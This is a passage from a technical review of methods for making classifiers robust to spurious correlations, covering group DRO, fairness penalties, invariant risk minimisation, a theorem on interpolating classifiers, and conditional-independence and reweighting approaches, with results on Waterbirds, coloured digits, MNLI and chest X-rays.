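On the celebrity photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was no better than ordinary training's with standard settings, but 49 points higher with strong weight decay. Strong weight decay and early stopping each lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, because a network that cannot fit everything keeps its average loss low by fitting the smallest group poorly. With strong weight decay, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly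 on Waterbirds. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MNLI, and early stopping lowered group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds by about 4 points.

The first two rows are an exception, because group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds with standard settings even though both networks fitted every training image. Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement in this regime, but their figures show one. The objective probably affected which of the many perfectly fitting networks training reached, since it gives rare groups more weight before the fit is complete.

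### Fairness penalties

Veldanda and colleagues repeated their MinDiff experiment on Waterbirds with finer control over model size. They took features from a frozen pre-trained network, randomly mapped them to between 10 and 10,000 new features, and trained a logistic regression on the result. With about 400 features or more, the regression could fit the whole training set. Below that point, a stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between backgrounds in how often the model missed waterbirds. Above it, the penalty affected neither this difference nor the error. Only a linear classifier was trained, so the problem does not depend on training a deep network.

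Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays to minimise the loss of whichever sex had the higher loss, which is group DRO with two groups. The difference in test AUC between men and women, averaged over five diseases, was 0.049, compared with 0.047 for ordinary training. A penalty on the difference between the two losses seemed to do better on consolidation, reducing the gap from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. The test set is small, so neither change is very certain.

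Their face recognition results are based on more data. A face recognition system learns features that place photographs of the same person close together. Theirs recognised men more accurately than women, so they changed the training loss to make the clusters for women tighter. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the system had never seen.

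### Invariant risk minimisation in larger networks

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that any network with zero training loss in every environment satisfies the full constraint of invariant risk minimisation, which requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. The loss cannot be negative, so a classifier with zero loss in every environment is optimal in all of them, whatever features it uses. The paper proves similar results for Chang and colleagues' game and for risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises the variance of the loss across environments.

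They tested this on the two-class coloured digits with 25% label noise, using smaller and smaller training sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test images with reversed colours.

| Training images | Ordinary | IRMv1 | Chang and colleagues' game | REx | Trained without the spurious colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 66.35 | 69.12 | 72.45 |
| 20,000 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 57.25 | 63.35 | 69.45 |
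| 10,000 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 34.28 | 43.17 | 66.99 |
| 5,000 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 25.42 | 32.55 | 64.15 |

With a tenth of the data, the network trained without the spurious colour lost 8 points and IRMv1 lost 41. Larger networks also did worse. On 10,000 images, REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units.

Lin and colleagues trained a network without any invariance penalty and plotted what the penalty would have been during training. It rose as the network learned the colours, then fell to zero as the network memorised its training images. At that point, changing the colour still changed 60% to 70% of the network's predictions on test images. When they applied the penalties, these also fell to zero, and 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour.

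Memorisation does not fully explain the losses on small datasets. In another of their experiments, a linear model with four inputs predicts a noisy number, so it cannot fit 500 examples perfectly. Yet IRMv1's squared error on test data was 13.75 with 500 examples and 2.15 with 5,000. Sampling error in the penalty is a more likely cause there, as in Kamath and colleagues' examples.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a stronger result for linear regression. If the spurious and random features together outnumber the training examples, a predictor that uses none of the invariant features can bring the whole objective to zero, regardless of how many environments there are or how much they differ. On 50,000 coloured digits, the accuracy of IRMv1 peaked at 68.5% with 160 hidden units and fell to 60.2% with 640. On 20,000 digits, the same increase in width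 lowered its accuracy by 27 points.

They also measured leakage, which is rare in this literature. A new network could predict the colour from the IRMv1 model's hidden features with 89.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Those features therefore can't be treated as free of colour information, but this alone doesn't prove that IRMv1 failed, because its penalty applies to the output and doesn't prevent the hidden features from containing colour.

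### Wald and colleagues' theorem

These experiments leave open whether a better objective could find an invariant classifier that also fits the training data perfectly. Wald and colleagues study the question in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

The core direction μ_c and the spurious direction μ_s are orthogonal, with lengths r_c and r_s. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. The strength of the spurious correlation is θ, between −1 and 1, and only θ differs between environments. The learner receives N = N₁ + N₂ examples, N₁ with θ = 1 and N₂ with another value, θ₂, each labeled with its environment.

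A linear classifier w predicts the sign of w·x. Its error in an environment with correlation θ is

Q[(w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖)]

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The robust error is the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, some negative θ makes the numerator zero, so the robust error is at least 50%. In this model, equalized odds and several other invariance criteria all amount to w·μ_s = 0.

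Zero training error would be too loose a definition of interpolation, because one can turn any model into an interpolating one by adding special cases for the training points. Wald and colleagues therefore use the normalised margin, the smallest value over the training set of

y w·x / (‖w‖ √(σ²d))

The factor √(σ²d) is roughly the length of an input. A classifier interpolates with margin γ if this value exceeds γ.

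Theorem 1 takes any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any positive γ up to 1/(4√N), any target error ε and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). It states that for some choice of r_c, r_s, σ and d, each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm that does not aim to interpolate learns a classifier with robust error below ε.
- The average of y·x over the training examples, used as a classifier, interpolates with a margin above 1/(4√N).
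- If the core and spurious directions are random, every classifier that a learner obtains from the data and that interpolates with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

Invariant interpolating classifiers do exist in the setting of the third part, and the core direction μ_c is one. Used as a classifier, it has a robust error of at most ε. If ε is below 1/(100N), it has less than a 1% chance of misclassifying any of the N training examples, and its margin is comparable to γ. But many other classifiers fit the data with similar or wider margins, and no algorithm can reliably pick out the invariant one. This result requires the directions to be random, because otherwise a learner could ignore the data and always output the right vector.

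### The proof

The first step is to show that only the part of w in the span of the training inputs matters. Split w into this part and a part perpendicular to all training inputs. The data don't determine the direction of μ_c outside their span, so that component of μ_c is equally likely to point in any direction within the remaining d − N dimensions. A fixed unit vector and a random unit vector in that space have an inner product of about 1/√(d − N), so they are nearly perpendicular when d − N is large. The perpendicular part of w therefore contributes almost nothing to w·μ_c or, by the same argument, to w·μ_s.

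This leaves classifiers of the form w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ. Wald and colleagues bound the ratio of w·μ_s to w·μ_c from below using Lagrange duality. For θ₂ = 0 a shorter calculation gives the idea. Scale the noise so that σ² = 1/d and scale w to length 1. In high dimensions the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and have length close to 1, so Σβᵢ² is about 1. Write B₁ and B₂ for the sums of the βᵢ in the two environments. Then

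w·μ_c ≈ r_c²(B₁ + B₂)

w·μ_s ≈ r_s²B₁

and the margin of an example in the first environment is about

βᵢ + r_c²(B₁ + B₂) + r_s²B₁

The theorem chooses signals so weak that the last two terms are small. Nearly all of an example's margin then comes from its own weight βᵢ, which means that the classifier has memorised the example's noise. If every margin exceeds γ, B₁ has to be at least about N₁γ. Since the squares of the weights add up to 1, B₂ is at most √N₂. Dividing gives

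w·μ_s / w·μ_c ≥ (r_s²/r_c²) / (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ))

approximately. To ignore the spurious direction, the weights in the first environment would have to cancel, but fitting those examples with a margin requires weights that are positive on average.

With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and γ at its largest permitted value, 1/120, the denominator is 2.5. Every interpolating classifier with that margin has a robust error of at least 50% if r_s² is more than 2.5 times r_c². With two environments of equal size, the factor is about 6.7.

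### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 covers only linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues conjecture that it extends to non-linear ones. It also shows only that bad parameter values exist, not that they are typical. Wald and colleagues point out that the core and spurious signals can be similarly strong, and θ₂ can take any value, if N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288. The formal guarantee for signals of similar strength therefore applies only when the second environment is less than 1/4,600 the size of the first, even at the largest γ. Judging by the calculation above, the constant is probably much larger than necessary.

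Another reason the theorem may not apply to pre-trained features is that its proof assumes the learner has no prior information about the core direction. A network that has already learned to recognise birds from millions of other photographs has some of this information, and its useful features may be strong and few. This could be why group DRO improved results on Waterbirds even though the model fit the training data perfectly.

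The theorem fixes γ before choosing a problem that is hard for that γ. With θ₂ = 0 again, averaging y·x over only the second environment gives a classifier that, in a high enough dimension, is almost perfectly invariant and gets every training example right. But its margin on the first environment is only about r_c²√N₂, which is below γ. So the theorem rules out interpolation with a margin fixed in advance, but not every classifier with zero training error.

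### Stopping short of a perfect fit

The simplest remedy is to keep the training loss above zero, so that the penalty still has errors to act on. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with weight decay, early stopping and flooding. Flooding replaces the classification loss L with

|L − b| + b

When L is above b, training proceeds as usual. When L falls below b, the gradient changes sign and pushes it back up.

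The table shows Veldanda and colleagues' test errors, in per cent, for predicting blond hair, with gender as B. They chose separate decision thresholds for men and women so that the percentages of blond men and blond women missed differed by at most 10 points. Networks of width 19 and 64 can fit the training set.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
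| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at b = 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

The table has no row for early stopping without MinDiff, so the improvement could come from early stopping alone. Another comparison makes this less likely. At width 64 with early stopping, the error fell from 5.45% to 4.79% and then 4.70% as the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 1 and 1.5. Without early stopping, it rose slightly, from 5.88% to 6.07%. The penalty seems to help when the model does not fit the training data perfectly.

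Stopping training when the total validation loss rose, rather than when the classification loss rose, gave an error of 6.80% instead of the 4.70% in the table. Flooding did best on the celebrity photographs but helped little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked better. Smaller batches helped only networks that were barely large enough to interpolate.

For invariant risk minimisation, the same remedies were less successful. Lin and colleagues trained IRMv1 on 10,000 coloured digits with different amounts of weight decay:

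| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| 0.001 | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| 0.01 | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| 0.1 | 50.47% | 50.44% |

In the first row, the network must have memorised many of the wrong labels, since it could reach only about 85% accuracy from colour and shape together. In the last row it is guessing. Early stopping brought the best result to 50.69%, 16 points below a network trained without the spurious colour. Stopping before the network fits the training data perfectly keeps the penalty above zero, but the network must also have learned the shapes by that point.

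### Limiting what the penalty can adjust

Wald and colleagues' two-stage algorithm lets the first stage interpolate and applies the invariance constraint afterwards. It splits the data from each environment in half. On the first halves, it computes one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging y·x. On the other halves, it looks for two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and predicts from

v₁(w₁·x) + v₂(w₂·x)

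It chooses v₁ and v₂ to fit the labels as well as possible, subject to the constraint that examples with y = +1 get the same average score in both environments. With unlimited data, this constraint means v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = ½, for example, the solution is v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1. The spurious parts of the two classifiers cancel, while half of the core part remains. Adjusting two weights is not enough to memorise hundreds of examples, so the constraint still restricts the solution.

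Wald and colleagues compared a version of this two-stage algorithm with ordinary training and five established methods, including IRMv1, REx and group DRO, in simulations with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. In low dimensions, the established methods were clearly more robust than ordinary training. As the dimension grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy and their robust accuracy approached that of ordinary training. IRMv1 became practically indistinguishable from ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and stayed robust.

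On Waterbirds, they used random features like those of Veldanda and colleagues and trained one classifier on images with water backgrounds and one on images with land backgrounds. The second stage combined the two with a MinDiff penalty. This reduced the gap in missed waterbirds by a modest 20% on average compared with the same method without the penalty, regardless of the number of features. With a single classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features. The experiment used the whole training set in both stages, so it supports having few parameters in the second stage but does not test the use of held-out data.

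Cherepanova and colleagues trained the whole network with fairness penalties applied to held-out X-rays, but this did not reduce the average AUC gap between men and women on the test set. The gap was 0.054 to 0.091, depending on the penalty, compared with 0.047 for ordinary training. They suggest that the network overfitted the penalty on the held-out images. However, the gap did not shrink on those images either (0.008 to 0.010, compared with 0.007), which points to their other explanation, that the penalties are poor proxies for a difference in AUC.

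*FRAPPE* (2023) describes a clearer case of overfitting, in MinDiff training on the Adult census data. Only 0.1% of the training set, a few dozen people, had group labels, while the classification loss used the whole set. The gap in false positives between groups soon vanished among those few people but kept growing on the test set. A penalty that covers too few examples for the number of weights it adjusts can therefore lose its signal even when the classifier is far from fitting all its data.

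Retraining only the last layer follows the same logic as the two-stage algorithm, and Wald and colleagues list it as a similar method. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in 2022 as a sufficient remedy for spurious correlations. The method is to train a network normally, freeze its features and fit a new last layer to data in which B no longer predicts the label. As Seo and colleagues found, this can raise worst-group accuracy, but the features still contain as much information about B as before. If the last layer has more inputs than there are balanced examples, it can also interpolate, and then needs its own regularisation.

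Zhou and colleagues restrict the whole network with Sparse IRM, which learns which connections to keep while learning the weights, up to a fixed number of connections. Spurious and random features usually outnumber the useful ones, so a small network has too few connections to memorise the training data with them. With 640 hidden units and 50,000 coloured digits, accuracy rose from 60.2% for IRMv1 to 73.6%, close to the 75% that label noise allows. A new network trained to predict colour from the features scored 50.0%, no better than chance. Removing connections only after training worked less well, with 69.3% accuracy on the digits and 83.4% accuracy when predicting colour from the features. On small photographs joined to MNIST digits, where the digit was the shortcut, Sparse IRM reached 63.9%, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for a network trained without the shortcut.

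The colour test is some of the best evidence that any of these methods removes a shortcut from the representation, although it covers only one easy dataset. The method's theory is less secure. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the sparsity limit selects the right features when the sample is large enough. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* later offered what it calls the "first correct" such analysis for finite samples, which implies that the earlier analysis contains an error.

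Lin and colleagues' own remedy, Bayesian IRM, estimates a probability distribution over last-layer classifiers for each environment, and another for all environments together. The penalty is the difference in how well classifiers drawn from the two distributions fit the environment's data. A single classifier may happen to fit every environment perfectly, but a whole range of plausible classifiers is less likely to. With 10,000 coloured digits, Bayesian IRM reached 66.4% accuracy, within a point of the network trained without the spurious colour, and with 5,000 it reached 60.0%. Training took up to one and a half times as long as with IRMv1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) still describes IRMv1 as prone to overfitting and proposes extending its penalty to artificial variations of the training environments.

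### Controlling the margin

Puli, Zhang, Wald and Ranganath argued in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) that the tendency of ordinary training to produce wide margins is itself a cause of shortcut learning. Suppose, for example, that there are 50 training examples. A stable feature always equals the label, ±1. A shortcut has the value ±2 and agrees with the label in 45 of the examples. Each example also has its own noise feature, which has size 10 in that example and is zero in all the others. The stable feature alone would classify every example correctly, but in the separator with the widest margin it contributes only 0.22 to the score, while the shortcut contributes 0.41. The separator uses the noise features to correct the five examples where the shortcut is wrong. These features don't help on new examples, so the classifier gets a new example wrong when its shortcut is misleading.

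Puli and colleagues propose losses that reward equal margins on all examples instead of ever wider ones. They prove that, in a linear task where the stable feature determines the label, equal margins lead the model to rely on that feature, and they report improvements on image and text tasks. Their approach needs no labels for B and no second stage of training. It would not help in the example above, because with the noise features the widest-margin separator already gives all 50 examples exactly the same margin.

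## Which independence condition the data call for, 2021 to 2026

Keeping a penalty active helps only if it enforces the right independence condition. Starting in 2021, several groups derived that condition from how the label, the bias variable and the input came to be related. They also identified data for which the usual condition is wrong or constrains almost nothing.

### A model of biased data

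Reimers and colleagues start with a signal S that determines the label, such as the features that make an animal a dog. The image shows both S and an unrelated feature B, such as the colour of the fur. B is independent of S when people use the classifier, but the way people collected the training images made the two dependent there. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion they suspect is malignant, so the scale is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

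The model assumes that B does not affect the label, so it does not fit every problem. For example, an employer might want to predict absences from work without taking pregnancy into account. If B is sex, then B affects the label, absences, itself.

The theorem about the optimal classifier is easiest to see in the linear version that they prove. Let N be noise independent of S, and let

B = α₁S + α₂N and Y = ζS

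The optimal classifier recovers S from the image and outputs Y. The output's covariance with B is ζα₁Var(S), which is not zero in biased data, so unconditional independence fails. Given Y, the output is constant, so R ⊥ B | Y holds.

That last step works for any classifier that is always right. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every image fully reveals S. If dark fur made animals harder to recognise, the best classifier would be less confident about dark animals, so its confidence would depend on colour even within a class.

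Reimers and colleagues compared the two conditions by training networks on 600 tiny images of green crosses and violet squares, then testing them on images in which colour and shape were unrelated. The label was the shape in one version and the colour in the other. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 100 runs for three ways of measuring dependence. Ordinary training reached 81.9% on shape and 79.1% on colour.

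| Measure of dependence | Shape, plain | Shape, given the label | Colour, plain | Colour, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| HSIC | 74.4 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 86.8 |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

Conditioning on the label helped in all six comparisons. The gain over ordinary training is clear for colour but only 2 to 3.5 points for shape, where the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points. Reimers and colleagues chose the settings using unbiased validation images, which most users would not have.

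Conditioning alone was not enough, though. One of their baselines, the adversary of Zhang and colleagues that receives the label, also aims at R ⊥ B | Y, but it reached only 74.7% and 75.0%, below ordinary training.

### Causal and anti-causal data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal without mentioning independence. Let X(b) be the input as it would have been if B had been b and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

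f(X(b)) = f(X(b′)) for all b and b′

For a digit, this means the prediction stays the same when only the background changes. Training data rarely contain the same handwriting on two backgrounds, so Veitch and colleagues derive the independence condition that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. That condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

In the anti-causal graph, arrows run from Y to X and from B to X, while Y and B are correlated, for instance through a common cause. Handwritten digits fit this graph, because the writer first decides on a 7 and then draws it. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that B does not affect. The only open route between that part and B passes through Y, so holding Y fixed closes it:

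f(X) ⊥ B | Y

Seo and colleagues justify conditioning on the label in the same way. In their graph, a shared context influences both B and Y, which creates a second path from B to the features that does not depend on the network reading B from the image.

In the causal graph, X causes Y, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful based on its text. If B and Y share a common cause, then Y is a joint effect of that cause and the text, and its two causes do not become dependent through Y unless Y is held fixed. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy unconditional independence, f(X) ⊥ B, and conditioning on Y can create a dependence between f(X) and B.

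For example, suppose half of the reviews are good and, independently, half are about gadgets. Only the gadget reviews contain jargon (B), and their readers vote more generously. Readers vote good reviews helpful every time if they are about gadgets and three times out of four otherwise. They vote poor reviews helpful one time out of four if they are about gadgets and never otherwise. If R is the quality of the review, I(R;B) is zero and removing the jargon would not change R. But among the helpful reviews, every poor one is about a gadget, so I(R;B|Y) is 0.092 bits and the conditional penalty penalizes R, even though R is the right representation.

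In another case that Veitch and colleagues cover, the causal graph again implies R ⊥ B | Y. This happens when the correlation comes from selecting examples by Y and B, with no common cause, and the parts of the input that B affects do not influence the label.

They tested both penalties with BERT, using a kernel distance between the outputs for different values of B. MNLI is anti-causal because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. With negation words as B, the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI, but the plain penalty did not improve on ordinary training. In anti-causal product reviews with an artificial marker added, the conditional penalty reduced how often predictions changed when the marker was swapped. A strong plain penalty did too, but it lowered accuracy.

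Neither independence condition guarantees invariance, which requires R to stay the same when any image is recoloured. Suppose each digit image also shows the result of a fair coin flip, and R records the class and whether the coin "matches" the colour (heads with red or tails with green). Once you know the class, knowing R doesn't help you predict the colour, yet recolouring any image changes R. This is possible because independence is a property of the whole dataset and can hold even if R depends on the colour of each image.

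### Correlations with few exceptions or none

Even where R ⊥ B | Y is the right condition, the penalty has an upper limit:

I(R;B|Y) = H(B|Y) − H(B|R,Y) ≤ H(B|Y)

This limit falls as the label predicts B more reliably. The table shows this for the two-colour digits, extending the earlier example in which 5% of shapes are misread. The third column shows how much the task loss falls when the network adds colour to its representation, and the last shows the smallest λ at which leaving colour out gives a lower objective value than including it.

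| Agreement of class and colour | Largest possible penalty (bits) | Task loss saved by using colour (bits) | λ needed to exclude colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.115 | 0.245 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.243 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.279 | 24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.286 | No value is enough |

The penalty weakens as the correlation between the shortcut and the label grows stronger. Dividing it by H(B|Y), as Hertweck and Räz do when they compare models, would restore its size except when the correlation is 100%, but the estimate would still depend on the few images that break the correlation.

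Reimers and colleagues varied the correlation between species and fur colour in photographs of cats and dogs. Each training set had 2,469 images, and the test images were unbiased. The share of cats with light fur always equalled the share of dogs with dark fur. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dogs with dark fur | H(B\|Y) (bits) | Ordinary training | Plain HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
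|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

Conditioning improved most on the plain penalty when 10% or 20% of the dogs were dark (by about 4 points), and nearly as much at 90% (3.4 points). When the data contained no exceptions to the bias, accuracy was close to 61% whatever the penalty. The conditional penalty beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 points, so even with exceptions in the data, it recovered little of the accuracy lost to the bias.

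The conditional penalties still helped with the crosses and squares, even though every training cross was green. In that experiment, B was the measured average colour, and noise made it vary slightly within each class. A penalty can discourage a network from tracking this variation, which may make the network rely less on colour in general. This reduction is not guaranteed, because a network that only distinguishes green from violet ignores the variation and so satisfies the condition while still relying on colour.

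This limit is a different problem from near-perfect training accuracy. A network that has memorised the exceptions can reduce an output penalty to zero, but the exceptions are still in the data, and stopping earlier or penalising R may restore the signal. If there are no exceptions, I(R;B|Y) is zero for every representation, whatever the training accuracy. Neither more images from the same source nor a held-out set would help.

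An experiment in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) separates the two problems. Networks predict a sound from a simulated video that shows one of eight events with one of eight appearances. The appearance is made to match the event with a set probability and is otherwise drawn at random, so one in eight of the random draws also matches. The table gives the squared error on new samples.

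| Probability of copying | Actual agreement | Error, appearance as in training | Error, random appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56.3% | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| 0.95 | 95.6% | 0.0011 | 0.0026 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.0010 | 0.1816 |

The networks did almost equally well on ordinary samples at every setting. They failed badly on samples with random appearances only when the training data had no exceptions to the correlation between appearance and event. Xu and colleagues prove that when this correlation is perfect, a predictor that uses only the appearance has the same training error as one that uses the event, so the data provide no basis for preferring either.

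They tested no correlations between 0.95 and 1, so the error may start to climb well before the correlation is perfect. They had also made the event harder to read than the appearance. As they strengthened the event's signal, the increase in error under a perfect correlation shrank from 263-fold to 2.7-fold. So even when the correlation is perfect, whether the network takes the shortcut depends partly on how easy each feature is to read.

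### Giving rare combinations more weight

When exceptions exist but are rare, one can count them more heavily. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call their method nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD). It gives each training example the weight

P(y) / P(y|b)

which makes B and Y independent in the weighted data. In the two-colour digits, matching images get a weight of 0.56 and mismatched ones a weight of 5, so each combination of class and colour makes up a quarter of the total.

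NuRD then learns a representation that predicts Y, with a penalty on the information that Y and R together carry about B. By the chain rule, this can be split in two ways:

I({Y,R};B) = I(Y;B) + I(R;B|Y) = I(R;B) + I(Y;B|R)

The weighting makes I(Y;B) zero, so the penalty equals I(R;B|Y), which is also the sum of the penalties for plain independence and sufficiency. On the weighted data, a representation that satisfies R ⊥ B | Y therefore satisfies all three conditions, and they no longer conflict.

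Weighting leaves the distribution of R for a given class and colour unchanged, so the same representations satisfy R ⊥ B | Y. But it changes the size of the penalty, which becomes 1 bit for a colour-only representation whether class and colour originally agreed in 90% or 99% of the images. Weighting also makes estimates noisier. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 3,600 equally weighted ones at 90% agreement and about 400 at 99%. At 100%, there are no images with mismatched class and colour to weight, a case that Puli and colleagues' theory rules out by assuming that every combination can occur.

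B need not be a recorded category. For the Waterbirds photographs, Puli and colleagues used the image border as B and trained a network to estimate P(y|b) from it. They used its estimates to weight only images it had not been trained on, because a network that had memorised its images would give them misleading weights.

The NuRD experiments used training data with a 90% spurious correlation and a test set that reversed it. The "ideal" column gives the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data for the bird images, and the highest accuracy that label noise allows for the digits.

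| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | – |

In the X-ray task, the spurious feature was which of two collections an image came from, and B was again the border. The 61% accuracy is modest, since guessing gives 50%, but ordinary training did worse than guessing. A variant that generated new images instead of weighting the existing ones reached 41% on the X-rays and was no better than chance on the birds. NuRD also estimates its penalty with a second network, which can still underestimate the dependence if it is undertrained.

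Puli and colleagues object that counterfactual invariance can discard useful information. If shapes are harder to read on red backgrounds, a good classifier should give the shape less weight when the background is red. Their theory therefore requires only Y ⊥ B | R on the weighted data, a weaker condition that lets R contain the background. They prove that predictions from any representation that meets this condition do at least as well as ignoring the input, whatever the correlation in the test data. Their algorithm uses the stricter joint penalty, which rules out some representations the theory allows, because training with the weaker one can get stuck at representations that contain only B and noise.

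### Comparing losses instead of features

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, study what independence guarantees on new data. They assume that the class frequencies and P(X|Y,B) stay the same, while the relationship between B and Y may change in any way. This assumption is plausible when Y and B cause X. Under it, if f(X) ⊥ B | Y, the expected loss stays the same however that relationship changes.

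Their measure of failure, conditional spurious variation (CSV), takes the expected loss for each value of B within a class, finds the largest difference between two of them, and averages that difference over the classes. They prove that

|test loss − training loss| ≤ |ordinary generalisation gap| + CSV

where the test loss and the ordinary gap are expected values over new data. The reason is simple. Within a class, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for each value of B. A change in the correlation changes only the weights, so it cannot move the average by more than the distance between the highest and lowest loss.

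When CSV is measured by error rate, a colour-only classifier of the two-colour digits has a CSV of 1, since it is always right on images whose colour matches the label and always wrong on the others. CSV remains 1 when colour and label agree in 99% of images, whereas the information penalty, I(R;B|Y), can then be at most 0.081 bits because exceptions are rare. But the CSV penalty falls to zero on the training set once the network fits every example, including the exceptions, even if R still contains the colour. CSV also needs at least one example of every combination of label and colour, and its sampling error depends on the size of the smallest group.

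To minimise CSV, Yi and colleagues write it as a minimax game. For each class k, F^k lists the differences in loss between all pairs of values of B, and an opponent chooses weights u that add up to 1:

min over θ: L(θ) + λ Σ p(k) · max over u: u·F^k(θ)

With a small entropy term added, the best weights have a closed form, softmax(F^k/ρ), where ρ sets the strength of that term, so there is no need to train an adversary. Small batches give noisy values of F^k, so the algorithm uses a running average. Yi and colleagues prove that at some point within T steps the squared gradient falls to the order of T^(−2/5), so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many steps. The proof assumes a smooth loss and shows only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be a good solution.

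The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Balanced sampling" means drawing training examples equally from each combination of class and B, or from each class if B is not available.

| Dataset | Balanced sampling, B recorded | Group DRO, B recorded | CSV, B recorded | Balanced sampling, no B | CSV, no B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 85.6 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
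| MNLI | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Toxic comments | 70.0 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 57.2 | 68.7 |

When B was recorded, the penalty outperformed balanced sampling by 6 to 7 points on two datasets and by less than 2 on the others. All the methods in the table use balanced sampling, which probably accounts for much of their success.

### Creating the missing combinations

If the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, exceptions have to be created. Xu and colleagues generate a copy of each video with the same event and a different appearance, then penalise the squared difference between the two predicted sounds. This tests counterfactual invariance directly. When the correlation was perfect in training, the penalty reduced the error on random appearances from 0.1816 to 0.0020. In another version, the network had to produce a tone for each MNIST digit, and each digit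 always had its own colour in training. On randomly coloured digits, the network produced the right tone 16% of the time without the penalty and 93% with it.

The new combinations seem to matter more than the form of the penalty. Xu and colleagues got equally good results without the penalty by training on the altered copies with the correct sounds as targets. The penalty was better only when few videos had recorded sounds, because it can also use videos without them.

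Such edits are harder to interpret outside a simulation. In 54% of cases, recolouring real videos changed the type of sound produced by MMAudio, a published video-to-audio model. Random noise of the same strength changed it in 65% of cases, so the model's sensitivity to colour is not evidence of a colour shortcut.

### Hidden subtypes within a class

Conditioning on the label assumes that B is unrelated to everything relevant within a class. Hu and Chen study data where this is false in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026). Suppose a model must distinguish walking from running using motion sensors, with the person's identity as B. Walking includes strolling and brisk walking, and some people hardly ever walk briskly. A brisk walk resembles a run, so the model needs to recognise it, but recognising it also reveals something about who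 is walking.

Let M be the subtype, and suppose each class has two equally common subtypes, one of which is red 90% of the time and the other green 90% of the time. Colour is then balanced within each class. A representation that identifies the subtype from shape alone still has I(R;B|Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Conditional independence therefore penalises it for the correlation between subtype and colour, just as plain independence penalised R = Y for the correlation between class and colour.

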